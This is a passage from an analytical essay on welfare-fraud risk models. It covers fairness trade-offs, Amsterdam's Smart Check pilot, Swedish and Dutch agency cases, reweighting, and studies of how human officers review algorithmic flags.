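FPR is the false positive rate and *p* is the base rate. PPV is the precision, or one minus the false discovery rate. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of irregular cases that the model misses. The equation follows from counting the wrong flags. The model correctly flags a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group, and for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the wrong flags as a share of the group. Dividing that by 1 − *p*, the share of people who are in order, gives the FPR.

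In the Amsterdam figures, about 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones were worth investigating. Suppose that, in both groups, a model's flags were right two-thirds of the time and it missed half of the applications worth investigating. The false positive rate would then be about 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 22% for Dutch ones. No adjustment can make all three measures equal across the groups unless the base rates are equal or the model separates the two kinds of case perfectly, the two exceptions named in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017).

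Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Honest people in one group are still more likely to be wrongly flagged than those in the other. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, the false positive rate would have been 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had applications that were in order.

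The choice of measure should depend partly on what a flag leads to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most when a flag only triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates when it can lead to detention. A welfare flag can lead to anything from a phone call to a home visit. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One reason to agree is that these rates can differ even when the same calibrated score and threshold apply to everyone, because honest people in one group have riskier-looking records.

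That argument depends on the base rates being accurate. If Amsterdam's investigators were too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, they caused part of the gap between 60% and 47%. A model trained on their decisions could then be unfair even if its flags appeared equally reliable for both groups.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam officials began designing Smart Check in 2019. Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy, said they wanted to check only the people who needed checking. By his figures, more than half of the investigations into applications found nothing wrong. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city expected the model to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt.

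The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model. Its 15 inputs included earlier benefits, assets and number of addresses, and it flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity.

The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, which were a poor match for the cases it would screen. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

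The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates that advises the city, persuaded officials to use fewer inputs and drop age, but in March 2022 it still called for an end to the experiment. It argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council was too afraid of another scandal ever to agree. But its objection about proportionality was serious, and a fairer model would not have answered it.

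The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

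### Reweighting the past

To correct the model, analysts reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. In the standard method, each case gets the weight

*w* = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

Suppose 400 of 1,000 past cases involve non-Western nationals and 600 involve Western ones, and investigators found 240 of the first group and 260 of the second worth investigating. That is half of all cases, so if nationality made no difference, the numbers would be 200 and 300. Each investigation-worthy non-Western case therefore gets a weight of 200/240, or 0.83, and each Western one gets 300/260, or 1.15. Among the other cases, the weights are 1.25 for non-Western nationals and 0.88 for Western ones. A model trained with these weights is less likely to give high scores for facts that are more common among non-Western nationals.

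After reweighting, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. But the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, and so did the gap in wrong flags between parents and non-parents. The city had not checked the results for parents.

*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) measured such side effects in 3,000 rounds of simulated data with known true outcomes. Reweighting pulls each group's predictions towards the overall average, which depends mostly on the larger group, so the smaller group's predictions move furthest. When the smaller group had a base rate of 7% and the larger one 10%, reweighting raised the share of the smaller group that the model flagged from 4.7% to 6.4%. The researchers were thinking of medicine, where a flag can bring extra care. On a fraud list, the same change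 would mean about a third more checks on the group with the lower rate of irregularities. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so an agency that monitored only accuracy would not notice.

Ionescu and colleagues simulated models that were given each person's group. Smart Check was not given this, so the weights could act only through other facts associated with nationality, which makes their effects harder to predict. The researchers also assumed that the labels were correct, but they accept that reweighting may correct a real bias where past officers treated a group unfairly.

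### The live pilot

The city argued in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the corrected Smart Check model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and could identify applications worth investigating better than an employee could. An employee would recheck every flagged application, and someone else would make the final decision. In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model.

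This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was no better at identifying applications that warranted it. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which fits the high share of investigation-worthy cases in the training data. The city could have raised the threshold, but that would not have explained why the bias had reversed.

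Chance may be part of the explanation. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants, a 22% gap would mean that about 132 women and 108 men were wrongly flagged. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the model treated the sexes equally. The reweighting may also have overcorrected, or different kinds of people may have applied in 2023. The published totals are not detailed enough to distinguish between these explanations.

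De Koning wanted another year of testing, although he acknowledged that the city could not say "definitely" that the model was not discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that stopping it meant going back to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. He is right that agencies should hold caseworkers to the same tests as models. But his objection is a weak defence of the pilot version, which was biased against the same groups as the caseworkers and no better at finding problems. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said her group had always considered the existing process discriminatory too.

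### Sweden's Social Insurance Agency

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency was much more secretive than Amsterdam. One of its models scored parents who claimed a benefit for staying at home with a sick child. In 2018 the agency's supervisor, ISF, concluded that the model did not meet the standard of equal treatment. Lighthouse Reports later obtained ISF's data on 6,129 people investigated in 2017, including 1,047 whom the agency had chosen at random. The random cases made it possible to estimate how often each group made mistakes. The table gives the ratios between groups.

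| Group | Compared with | Selected by the model | Wrongly selected, among people with no mistakes | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign background | Swedish background | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree | Degree | 3.3 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below-median income | Above-median income | 3.0 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

The measures conflict for people with a foreign background, as they did in Amsterdam, but all three agree for women. The random sample showed that women made no more mistakes than men, so the agency couldn't attribute the difference between the sexes to unequal base rates.

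The agency later designed its own fairness procedure, which compares each group's share of a random sample with its share of the flagged cases. The model fails if a group's share of the flags is at least double or at most half its share of the sample, or if the two differ by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up about 44% of the random sample, so their share of the flags could fall almost to 22% before the model failed. At that point, the model would flag about 3.5 times as many women as men.

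Only groups that fail this test go on to a second one. It compares a group's share of all flags with its share of correct flags and allows a difference of 10 percentage points. If women made up 50% of the flagged cases but only 41% of the correct ones, flags on women would be right about 30% less often than flags on men, and the model would still pass. The reporters applied both tests to the 2017 data. Only people with higher education failed the first test and no group failed the second, so the agency would not have had to change anything. The reporters called the procedure self-serving. Whatever the agency's motives, its limits are too loose to detect the differences in the table.

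The agency rejected ISF's conclusions and questioned whether ISF's tests were an accepted way to measure equal treatment. It did not dispute the reporters' analysis, but argued that being wrongly selected is not a disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. That safeguard may protect a parent's entitlement, but she still has to go through the investigation. The agency also said that its models were more accurate than random selection, and that publishing details would help fraudsters.

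The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. According to IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), the agency stopped using the model that summer, and IMY closed the case in November without ruling on whether the model had been lawful. In Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency said it had stopped in order to assess whether the model complied with new European AI rules. It also said it now receives absence data from employers and expects the data to be fairly accurate.

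### Proxies

Smart Check flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, although nationality was not one of its inputs. This can happen when a model uses proxies, which are facts associated with a protected characteristic. Even a simple rule can contain proxies. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, looked for students who claimed a grant for living away from their parents but had not moved out. It gave each student a risk score based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address.

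In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) examined a rule that gave higher risk scores to students in vocational education and students living near their parents. They found that both groups were also more likely to have a non-European migration background. An official could have read the whole rule in a minute and found no mention of origin. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

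Removing every proxy is rarely practical, because almost any useful fact is more common in some groups than in others. Distance from the parents' home is also relevant to whether a student has moved out. European law can allow a rule that disadvantages one group if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. An agency relying on this exception should be able to show that using the fact improves its checks enough to justify the extra burden, and DUO had no such justification for its rule.

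### Whether to collect protected characteristics

The disparity at DUO went unnoticed for more than ten years. After people raised concerns, DUO asked Statistics Netherlands for figures on students' countries of birth and origin. The statistics office supplied rounded totals, so the auditors could compare groups without learning any individual student's background.

Holstege and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need protected data. A program sorted 214,599 students into clusters to find groups that the rule treated differently. The rule rated half of one cluster as high risk, compared with 19% and 3% of the other two. The official totals suggested that 41% of the students in that cluster had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% in the others. Without those totals, the auditors would have learned only that the rule gave higher risk ratings to vocational students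 living near their parents, which was already clear from the rule itself. Clustering can suggest where to look, but auditors still need information about who belongs to which group.

Agencies sometimes present not collecting sensitive data as a safeguard. The City of Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, says that the welfare department does not ask about or record religion and origin, so that this information cannot influence decisions. This may prevent officers from using the information, but it also prevents the city from checking whether decisions differ by religion. However, a welfare agency that records claimants' religions could misuse the data, and claimants may refuse to answer, as many did when the British welfare department asked voluntary equality questions.

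European law places special restrictions on using data about ethnicity, religion and health, but not age or gender. Amendments to the EU's AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026 according to IAPP, give organisations more freedom to use sensitive data to find and correct bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that organisations may do this only if it is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and that they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. Agencies can therefore start testing for bias before 2 December 2027, when the Act's duties for many high-risk systems take effect, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

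Officers don't need to see any of this data. A statistics office can hold it, or the agency can run tests that outsiders design and return only the totals, as Amsterdam did for the reporters. In the second case, outsiders have to trust the agency's figures, and Amsterdam could not fully reproduce some of its figures.

The Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism recommended halting data-driven fraud profiling until safeguards are in place, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). Amnesty International (2026) offers legal and scientific arguments for contesting such systems.

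Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam, warned the city that a model corrected for nationality could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in particular postcodes. Testing for this takes a lot of data. Eight yes-or-no characteristics make 256 combinations, so if the 1,600 applicants in the pilot were spread evenly, there would be about six people in each. A national agency that scores a million requests a year would have about 3,900 in each, but it would need to know which combination each person belonged to.

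## What human review adds to the score

Agencies often answer worries about wrong or unfair scores by pointing out that an officer makes the final decision. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency said this when reporters found that its model disadvantaged women. On this argument, a flag that is wrong or that nobody can explain matters little, because a person looks at the case before the agency changes the benefit.

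For that to work, the officer needs information the model didn't use, enough time to look at it, and the freedom to disagree with the flag. She also has to disagree in the right cases, which is much harder for an agency to check.

In the invented list of 500 flagged households, 45 are irregular and 455 are in order. Suppose officers dismiss 80% of the flags on honest households and 20% of those on irregular ones. They dismiss 373 flags and act on 127, and 36 of the 127 (28%) are irregular. If they had dismissed 373 flags at random, only about 11 of the remaining 127 households would be irregular, the same 9% as in the full list. Officers overrule the model equally often in both cases, so an agency that only counts overrides can't tell whether its officers are adding anything. However good the officers are, the honest families on the list still have to go through the check.

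### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists first documented automation bias in fields such as aviation and healthcare. It can lead people to act on a false alarm, or to miss a problem because no alarm went off. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands that tested whether it also affects public sector decisions.

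Participants imagined that they sat on a school board and had to choose which of three teachers would lose her job. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. The researchers told everyone that the scores were 95% accurate, but told some that an algorithm had produced them and others that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to rely on the score or the evaluation.

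| Participants | Number | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public, February 2020 | 605 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Members of the public, March 2020 | 904 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Civil servants, February 2021 | 1,345 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most people in every group chose the teacher with the worst written evaluation. The small differences among members of the public could easily be due to chance, and the civil servants trusted the algorithm less than they trusted the consultants, so these results don't show automation bias.

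The task made it easy to disagree with the score, though. The contrary evidence was in the same table as the score, and participants had no queue of other cases and no supervisor to satisfy. A welfare officer may have to request the bank statement that would prove a flag wrong and wait two weeks for it. Participants also made the decision only once. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials could become more deferential after repeatedly using a system that is usually right.

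### Following advice that fits a stereotype

People may also follow a score more readily when it fits a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. To test for it, they gave the lowest-scoring teacher a typical Dutch surname in half of the cases and El Amrani, a surname common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, in the other half.

In the March 2020 study, 12.3% of participants of Dutch descent followed the low score when the teacher was called El Amrani, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch name. This is weak evidence that the name mattered, because a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about one time in twelve if it made no difference. Most of the gap came from people who thought consultants had produced the score (12.9% against 6.2%). Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The study was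 too small to establish whether the source of the score mattered.

The civil servants did the opposite. 5.0% followed the low score against the teacher called El Amrani, compared with 8.3% for the teacher with a Dutch name. They answered the survey a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and a third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination, though nobody knows whether this caution lasted. They also accept that some civil servants may have given the answers they thought looked best.

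### Overseers of fair and discriminatory AI

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested whether professionals would correct an AI they knew might discriminate. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

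About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from an AI trained without the applicants' gender or nationality. The rest had advice from an AI that used both, which strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The warning had no detectable effect, since people followed the discriminatory AI as much as the fair one. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. Those with the fair AI favoured Germans but not women, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men and Germans.

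They often went against the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI, so their disagreements made their choices worse on average. However, the AI graded people from the same group of 528 it had been trained on, an advantage that a live welfare model lacks. People can overrule a model often and still pass on its bias, because the model only has to change some of their decisions.

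In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI and complained that they never learned whether their choices had turned out well. They also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair. A welfare officer whose managers praise her for savings might do the same.

Officers can also undo an agency's deliberate correction to its model. Suppose an agency adjusts its model so that it wrongly flags the same number of people in two groups, 100 in each. If officers dismiss 50 of those flags in one group and 30 in the other, 50 honest people in the first group and 70 in the second will still face a full investigation. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) make the general argument in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*. If officers are free to choose any outcome, the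 managers who picked the model do not control its effects. Even if officers may change only a small share of its recommendations, managers can pick the wrong model by ignoring how officers will use it. They propose explaining to officers the agency's aims as well as how the model works.

### Child welfare screeners who saw wrong scores

A system fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a test of whether real officials notice wrong scores. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the risk that a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the risk of removal scores 18 or more, the screen marks the investigation as mandatory, and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip it. The fault set some of the tool's inputs to zero,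 so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with staff's decisions. Staff investigated 66% of the reports marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake. Neither figure is an error rate, because a report whose correct score was lower may still deserve an investigation.

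Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. They also seem to have chosen well, since the county later provided services in more than half of the underestimated cases that staff investigated, compared with 15% of the others.

Staff reacted much less when a score was too high, except in the highest band. This is worrying for fraud lists, because honest households are sent to an officer for review when their scores are too high.

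De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff did as well as they did partly because they could still open the original records, which were correct. They had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed. An officer who has only worked from a risk list may not have that skill.

### What caseworkers said about the scores

The Allegheny figures show what staff decided but not how they reasoned. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The county randomly chose which teams could see a risk score, also from 1 to 20. The teams that could see the score discussed each report and reached a first view before looking at it. A report took about 12 minutes on average.

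Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". They didn't question a score that matched their decision, and when it didn't match, they usually explained why the tool was wrong.

Some of those explanations were sound. The tool used only past records, so it couldn't account for an injury described in the new report. Other explanations were mistaken. Caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the tool didn't use them.

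Only two decisions changed because of a score. In both, the team had planned to take no action but followed up the report after seeing its score, which was 16 in one case and 20 in the other. Across all the scored reports, the researchers found no significant link between the score and the decision.

These caseworkers neither deferred to the tool nor learned much from it. A team that accepts a score when it matches their own judgment and explains it away when it doesn't would make almost the same decisions without it. The study covers one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them.

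### From child welfare to benefits

Both child welfare studies suggest that officials who have their own evidence will use it. A call to a child welfare hotline contains an allegation about a particular family, which staff can compare with the score. But a household may be on a fraud list only because of its score, in which case the benefits officer has no other evidence to compare it with until she has asked for documents.

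She also sees only high scores, because a household needs one to be on the fraud list. Douglas County's teams saw low, middling and high scores, and treated only some of them as important. If officers react to extreme scores, they may treat the whole list as alarming, including the household in 480th place with a 6% chance of an irregularity.

How much people defer to an algorithm also depends on the type of question. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias concerns questions that somebody could answer now, such as whether an engine is failing. People have tended to distrust algorithms when the task is to predict what someone will do. Child welfare screening is mostly prediction, whereas a benefit check concerns a present fact, such as whether a cleaner has an undeclared bank account. Benefit checks may therefore be closer to the work in which people defer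 too much. But the officer can also settle the question with a bank statement, while a child welfare screener has no way to check what will happen in the future.

The time officers have to review a case varies between agencies. Agents on Britain's Targeted Case Review each completed about three or four reviews a week in 2024-25. If those averages reflect the time they spend on a case, they have far longer than 12 minutes. In Michigan, the MiDAS system made most of its fraud findings without an investigator.

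Michigan's benefits system also provides some evidence. Officials later reversed a much smaller share of the fraud findings that an investigator had handled than of those that the computer had made alone. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the investigators' involvement may not explain the whole difference. Even so, people left wrong fraud findings in place in thousands of the cases they looked at.

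### Whether explanations improve decisions

Giving officers an explanation with each score could help them spot bad scores, but it could also make all scores more convincing, including the bad ones. Suppose officers now act on 60% of the flags on the invented list, and explanations raise that to 80% for right and wrong flags alike. Officers would then act against 9 more irregular households and 91 more honest ones. Explanations help only if they make officers agree more with correct flags than with wrong ones, so an experiment must include wrong flags to show whether explanations help.

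*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews several older experiments in which explanations didn't help people use predictions better. In some, people trusted wrong recommendations more when they came with an explanation, and in one this happened even though the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In another, people who could see a model's internal workings were worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes.

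In the European Commission's experiment, everyone who had an AI's advice also saw how much each of an applicant's traits had counted. People with the discriminatory AI could see that it gave applicants credit for being men, but they still followed it as much as others followed the fair one. This shows that seeing a bias and being warned about it isn't enough to make people correct it. Because nobody got the advice without the explanations, the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped or hurt.

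The Douglas County transcripts suggest that officials may not use an explanation even when it is on the screen. Beside each score, the tool displayed the share of children with that score whom the county was likely to remove from home within two years. This was under 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20. In the transcripts, caseworkers talked only about the score, and nobody picked a percentage above which a report deserved an investigation. Their training had lasted three hours, and some admitted they had not read the materials.

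Without an explanation, though, people invent their own. The caseworkers dismissed a score when they guessed that alcohol or a long family history had raised it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that listing the inputs on the screen could have helped or hurt in Allegheny. Staff might have noticed the false zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records.

None of these studies tested explanations on benefits officers. On this evidence, an explanation is more useful for helping an officer choose which record to check than for convincing her that the score is right.

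### Hiding the score

When the DWP uses its model for Universal Credit advances, it hides the score from caseworkers rather than explaining it, and mixes control cases into the ones they review.

An officer who can't use a score to support a hunch has to base her decision on the documents, which makes her review a more independent check on the model. She can still bring her own prejudices to the documents, as Amsterdam's caseworkers did.

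Hiding the score also makes the department's statistics more trustworthy. Suppose officers who can't see the flags wrongly refuse 5% of the honest households on the invented list. Recorded precision is then 13.6%, as calculated earlier. If seeing the flag made officers more suspicious, so that they wrongly refused 10%, recorded precision would rise to 18.1%. The model would look more precise only because its flags had led officers to make more mistakes, and a version retrained on those outcomes would learn from those mistakes.

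How well this works depends on the share of random cases. If an agency adds 50 randomly chosen households to a list of 500 flagged ones, an officer who knows this can assume that any case is 91% likely to have come from the model. To make the chance even, the agency would have to add 500 random households, about 485 of which would have correct claims. With the values used earlier, checking a random household costs £38.80 more than it gains, counting the burden on honest families, so adding 50 would have a net cost of about £1,940 and adding 500 about £19,400. The expense can be worthwhile because these checks also let the agency measure how much better than chance its model is.

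The officer loses information as well. She can't spend longer on a case with a very high score, and she has no hint about where to look. If a duplicate address caused the flag, she may check the family's income and approve the payment without correcting the register.

If the claimant later asks why she had to wait for her money when her neighbour did not, the officer can explain which documents she checked and why she accepted them. But the officer can't tell the claimant, a supervisor or an adviser why the department picked the request, or even whether it was flagged by the model or chosen at random. The agency could avoid much of this problem by recording why it selected each case and showing the officer that record only after she has decided, so that the score doesn't influence her decision.

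### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and found that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argues that people mostly can't. Police in London, for example, thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled recommendations to release defendants, and were harsher towards black defendants than white ones with the same risk score.

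Agencies adopt a model because they think it predicts better than their staff, yet they then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions. Green finds a similar contradiction in a Wisconsin ruling. The court let judges use risk scores in sentencing, but it defended one sentence on the ground that the judge would have passed it without the score, and there is no reason to have a score that never changes a decision.

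Green also objects that oversight rules make a doubtful model seem safe and shift blame from the managers who bought it to the employee who used it. This objection would apply even if officers were good at reviewing scores. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, even though by his own account the software was wrong 96% of the time. A benefits officer could similarly be blamed for a wrongful refusal when her managers had sent her a list on which nine in ten flags were wrong.

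He doesn't want algorithms to decide alone. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why a model is suitable for the decision and include evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could use the model only after the public had reviewed and approved that justification.

Green's claim about what people can do is too sweeping. In the Allegheny study, which he mentions as an exception, trained staff with good records caught many of the wrong scores. But this doesn't weaken his proposal much, because Allegheny's success depended on conditions that another agency may not have. An agency that relies on its officers to catch the model's mistakes should be able to show that they do, for example by having experienced staff recheck a random sample of both accepted and dismissed flags.

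### Proposals for better review

Other reformers would focus on improving the officer's working conditions. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) make proposals for American benefits agencies in *Rethinking the Loop*, written for two advocacy organisations, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub. They drew on existing research and a workshop with officials, experts and benefit recipients. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows which oversight methods work best in benefits.

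They want agencies to hire more reviewers as the number of algorithmic decisions grows, and to count that cost before buying a system, because it will reduce the expected savings. If reviewers fall behind, the agency should consider deciding in the claimant's favour. On a list where 91% of households are in order, that would mostly help honest people, though an agency would need an exception for organised identity theft.

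One recommendation, which the Allegheny study supports, is to give officers the raw data. Another is to show officers the algorithm's output only after they have made a first judgement, because experiments suggest that wrong advice then sways them less. Caseworkers in Douglas County worked in this order and changed only two decisions. The order helps less with a fraud list, because an officer knows that a household is under suspicion as soon as she opens the file. The agency would also have to mix in control cases.

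Two of Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban's proposals need more care. The first is to show officers which factors contributed to a result and how much each one counted. The older experiments suggest that this could make officers trust bad scores more, and Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban themselves warn that unnecessary explanations can do harm. The second is to have managers investigate if officers suddenly overrule the system less often. A sudden drop is a useful warning, but a steady rate doesn't mean that officers are dismissing the right flags.

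If officers keep correcting the same mistake, the agency should fix the system instead of relying on them to catch it every time. This could mean merging duplicate addresses in the register.

### The errors of officers without a model

Defenders of risk scores can fairly reply that officers working without a model make mistakes too, so the weaknesses of human review also count against the old system. In the European Commission's experiment, the professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans, and the fair AI removed one of those biases. The school board participants reacted to a Moroccan surname at least as much when they thought people, rather than a model, had produced the score.

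Before Allegheny County introduced the tool, staff investigated 58% of the reports that it would have marked as mandatory. Afterwards, they investigated 71%. Staff still investigated about 45% of all reports, so the change was in which reports they chose. The share of investigations that led to no services and no link to an existing case fell from 63% to 56%. Other changes could have contributed, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that policy or the type of calls changed at the time. Even with faulty scores, staff probably chose better with the tool than without it.

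This reply supports using a model that improves on what officers already do, and an agency has to measure the performance of both the model and its officers to know whether its model does. Rotterdam's model was only modestly better than random selection, and Amsterdam's was no better than its caseworkers. An agency could follow Douglas County and give the score to some teams, chosen at random, but not to others. It could then compare how many irregular households each group finds and how many honest ones it refuses.

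## How an officer can act on a flag without reasons

Testing a model and the officers who use it takes months, but an officer with a flagged file has to do something with it today, even if nobody can tell her why the household was flagged. An unexplained score can be a good enough reason to look at the household's file, but it isn't enough on its own to take money away.

### Random checks and anonymous tips

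An agency that checks households at random has no specific reason to suspect any of them. If officers may check a randomly chosen household with a 3% chance of an irregularity, it seems odd to forbid them to check one with a 9% chance only because nobody can explain the number.

Random selection spreads the burden of checks more evenly than a model does. If an agency picks 500 of its 10,000 households at random each year, each household will face a check once every twenty years on average. A household whose score stays high because of three old addresses could face one every year. Random selection also can't single out migrants or mothers. A flag is therefore as good a reason for a check as a random draw only if the agency has tested the model for unequal treatment and limits how often it checks the same household.

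An anonymous tip also differs from a flag because it makes a specific allegation, which the officer can check and the household can deny. If a neighbour phones to say that a claimant works at the market on Saturdays, she may be lying out of spite, and the officer can't question her later but can ask the market. However, an agency can count how often a model's flags are right, while it knows nothing about an anonymous caller's reliability.

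In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the US Supreme Court ruled that police should not have searched a teenager just because an anonymous caller said he was carrying a gun. The caller described his clothes and the bus stop correctly, but anybody could have seen those. The police needed some support for the claim about the gun. The case was about police searches, not benefits, but a flag needs the same kind of support before an officer does anything serious.

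That support has to come from facts the model has not already used, such as a bank statement. Suppose the officer notices three addresses in the file and takes them as confirmation of the flag. The model has already used them to multiply the odds of an irregularity by about 1.5. If she counts them again, she will raise her estimate from 9% to about 13% without having learned anything new.

### What a flag can support

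| Act | Is a flag enough? | What else the officer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a check | Yes | Nothing, if she would check a randomly chosen household in the same way |
| Asking for documents | Yes, if the request is short | A condition of the benefit that each document helps to prove |
| Visiting the home | No | A specific question that documents and a phone call have not settled |
| Suspending payments | No | Strong evidence of an irregularity, and a likely loss that the agency could not recover |
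| Ending or reducing benefit | No | A fact that breaks a particular rule, and the household's answer to it |
| Reclaiming money | No | The dates and amounts of the overpayment |
| Imposing a penalty | No | Evidence that the claimant acted dishonestly |

With the values used earlier, suspending a benefit before a check required an 83% chance of an irregularity, and even the 100 households with the highest scores had a 20% chance. The later acts need more than a high probability. To end a benefit, an officer has to know which condition the household fails to meet and since when. To reclaim money, she also has to know how much the agency overpaid. A score contains none of this information. A penalty depends on what the claimant knew, and Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban consider AI poorly suited to judging whether somebody intended to deceive the government.

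Even a much better model would not justify ending benefits on a flag alone. If flags were right 95% of the time, an agency could end 100 benefits and make only five mistakes, which may be fewer than its officers make now. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen discussed a similar problem in 1977. Suppose 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 have paid. Any one spectator probably got in without paying, but it seems wrong to make him pay damages on that basis alone. Philosophers still disagree about why, but the reason is simpler for benefits. The five eligible families would not know what they had to disprove, and an officer could usually have identified them by looking at a few documents.

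In Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot, different people screened the flag, investigated the application and made the decision, according to the Algorithm Register. The investigator had to convince the decision-maker, who worked in another department. This separation only works if the decision-maker sees the evidence itself, since she may never speak to the applicant.

### A procedure for checking a flagged household

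An officer can check a flagged household properly without knowing why the model flagged it.

1. Check the age and source of the data. The officer finds out who recorded each important fact, when they did so, and whether it belongs to this person. If software matched a record on a name alone, she confirms the match before she asks the household about it.
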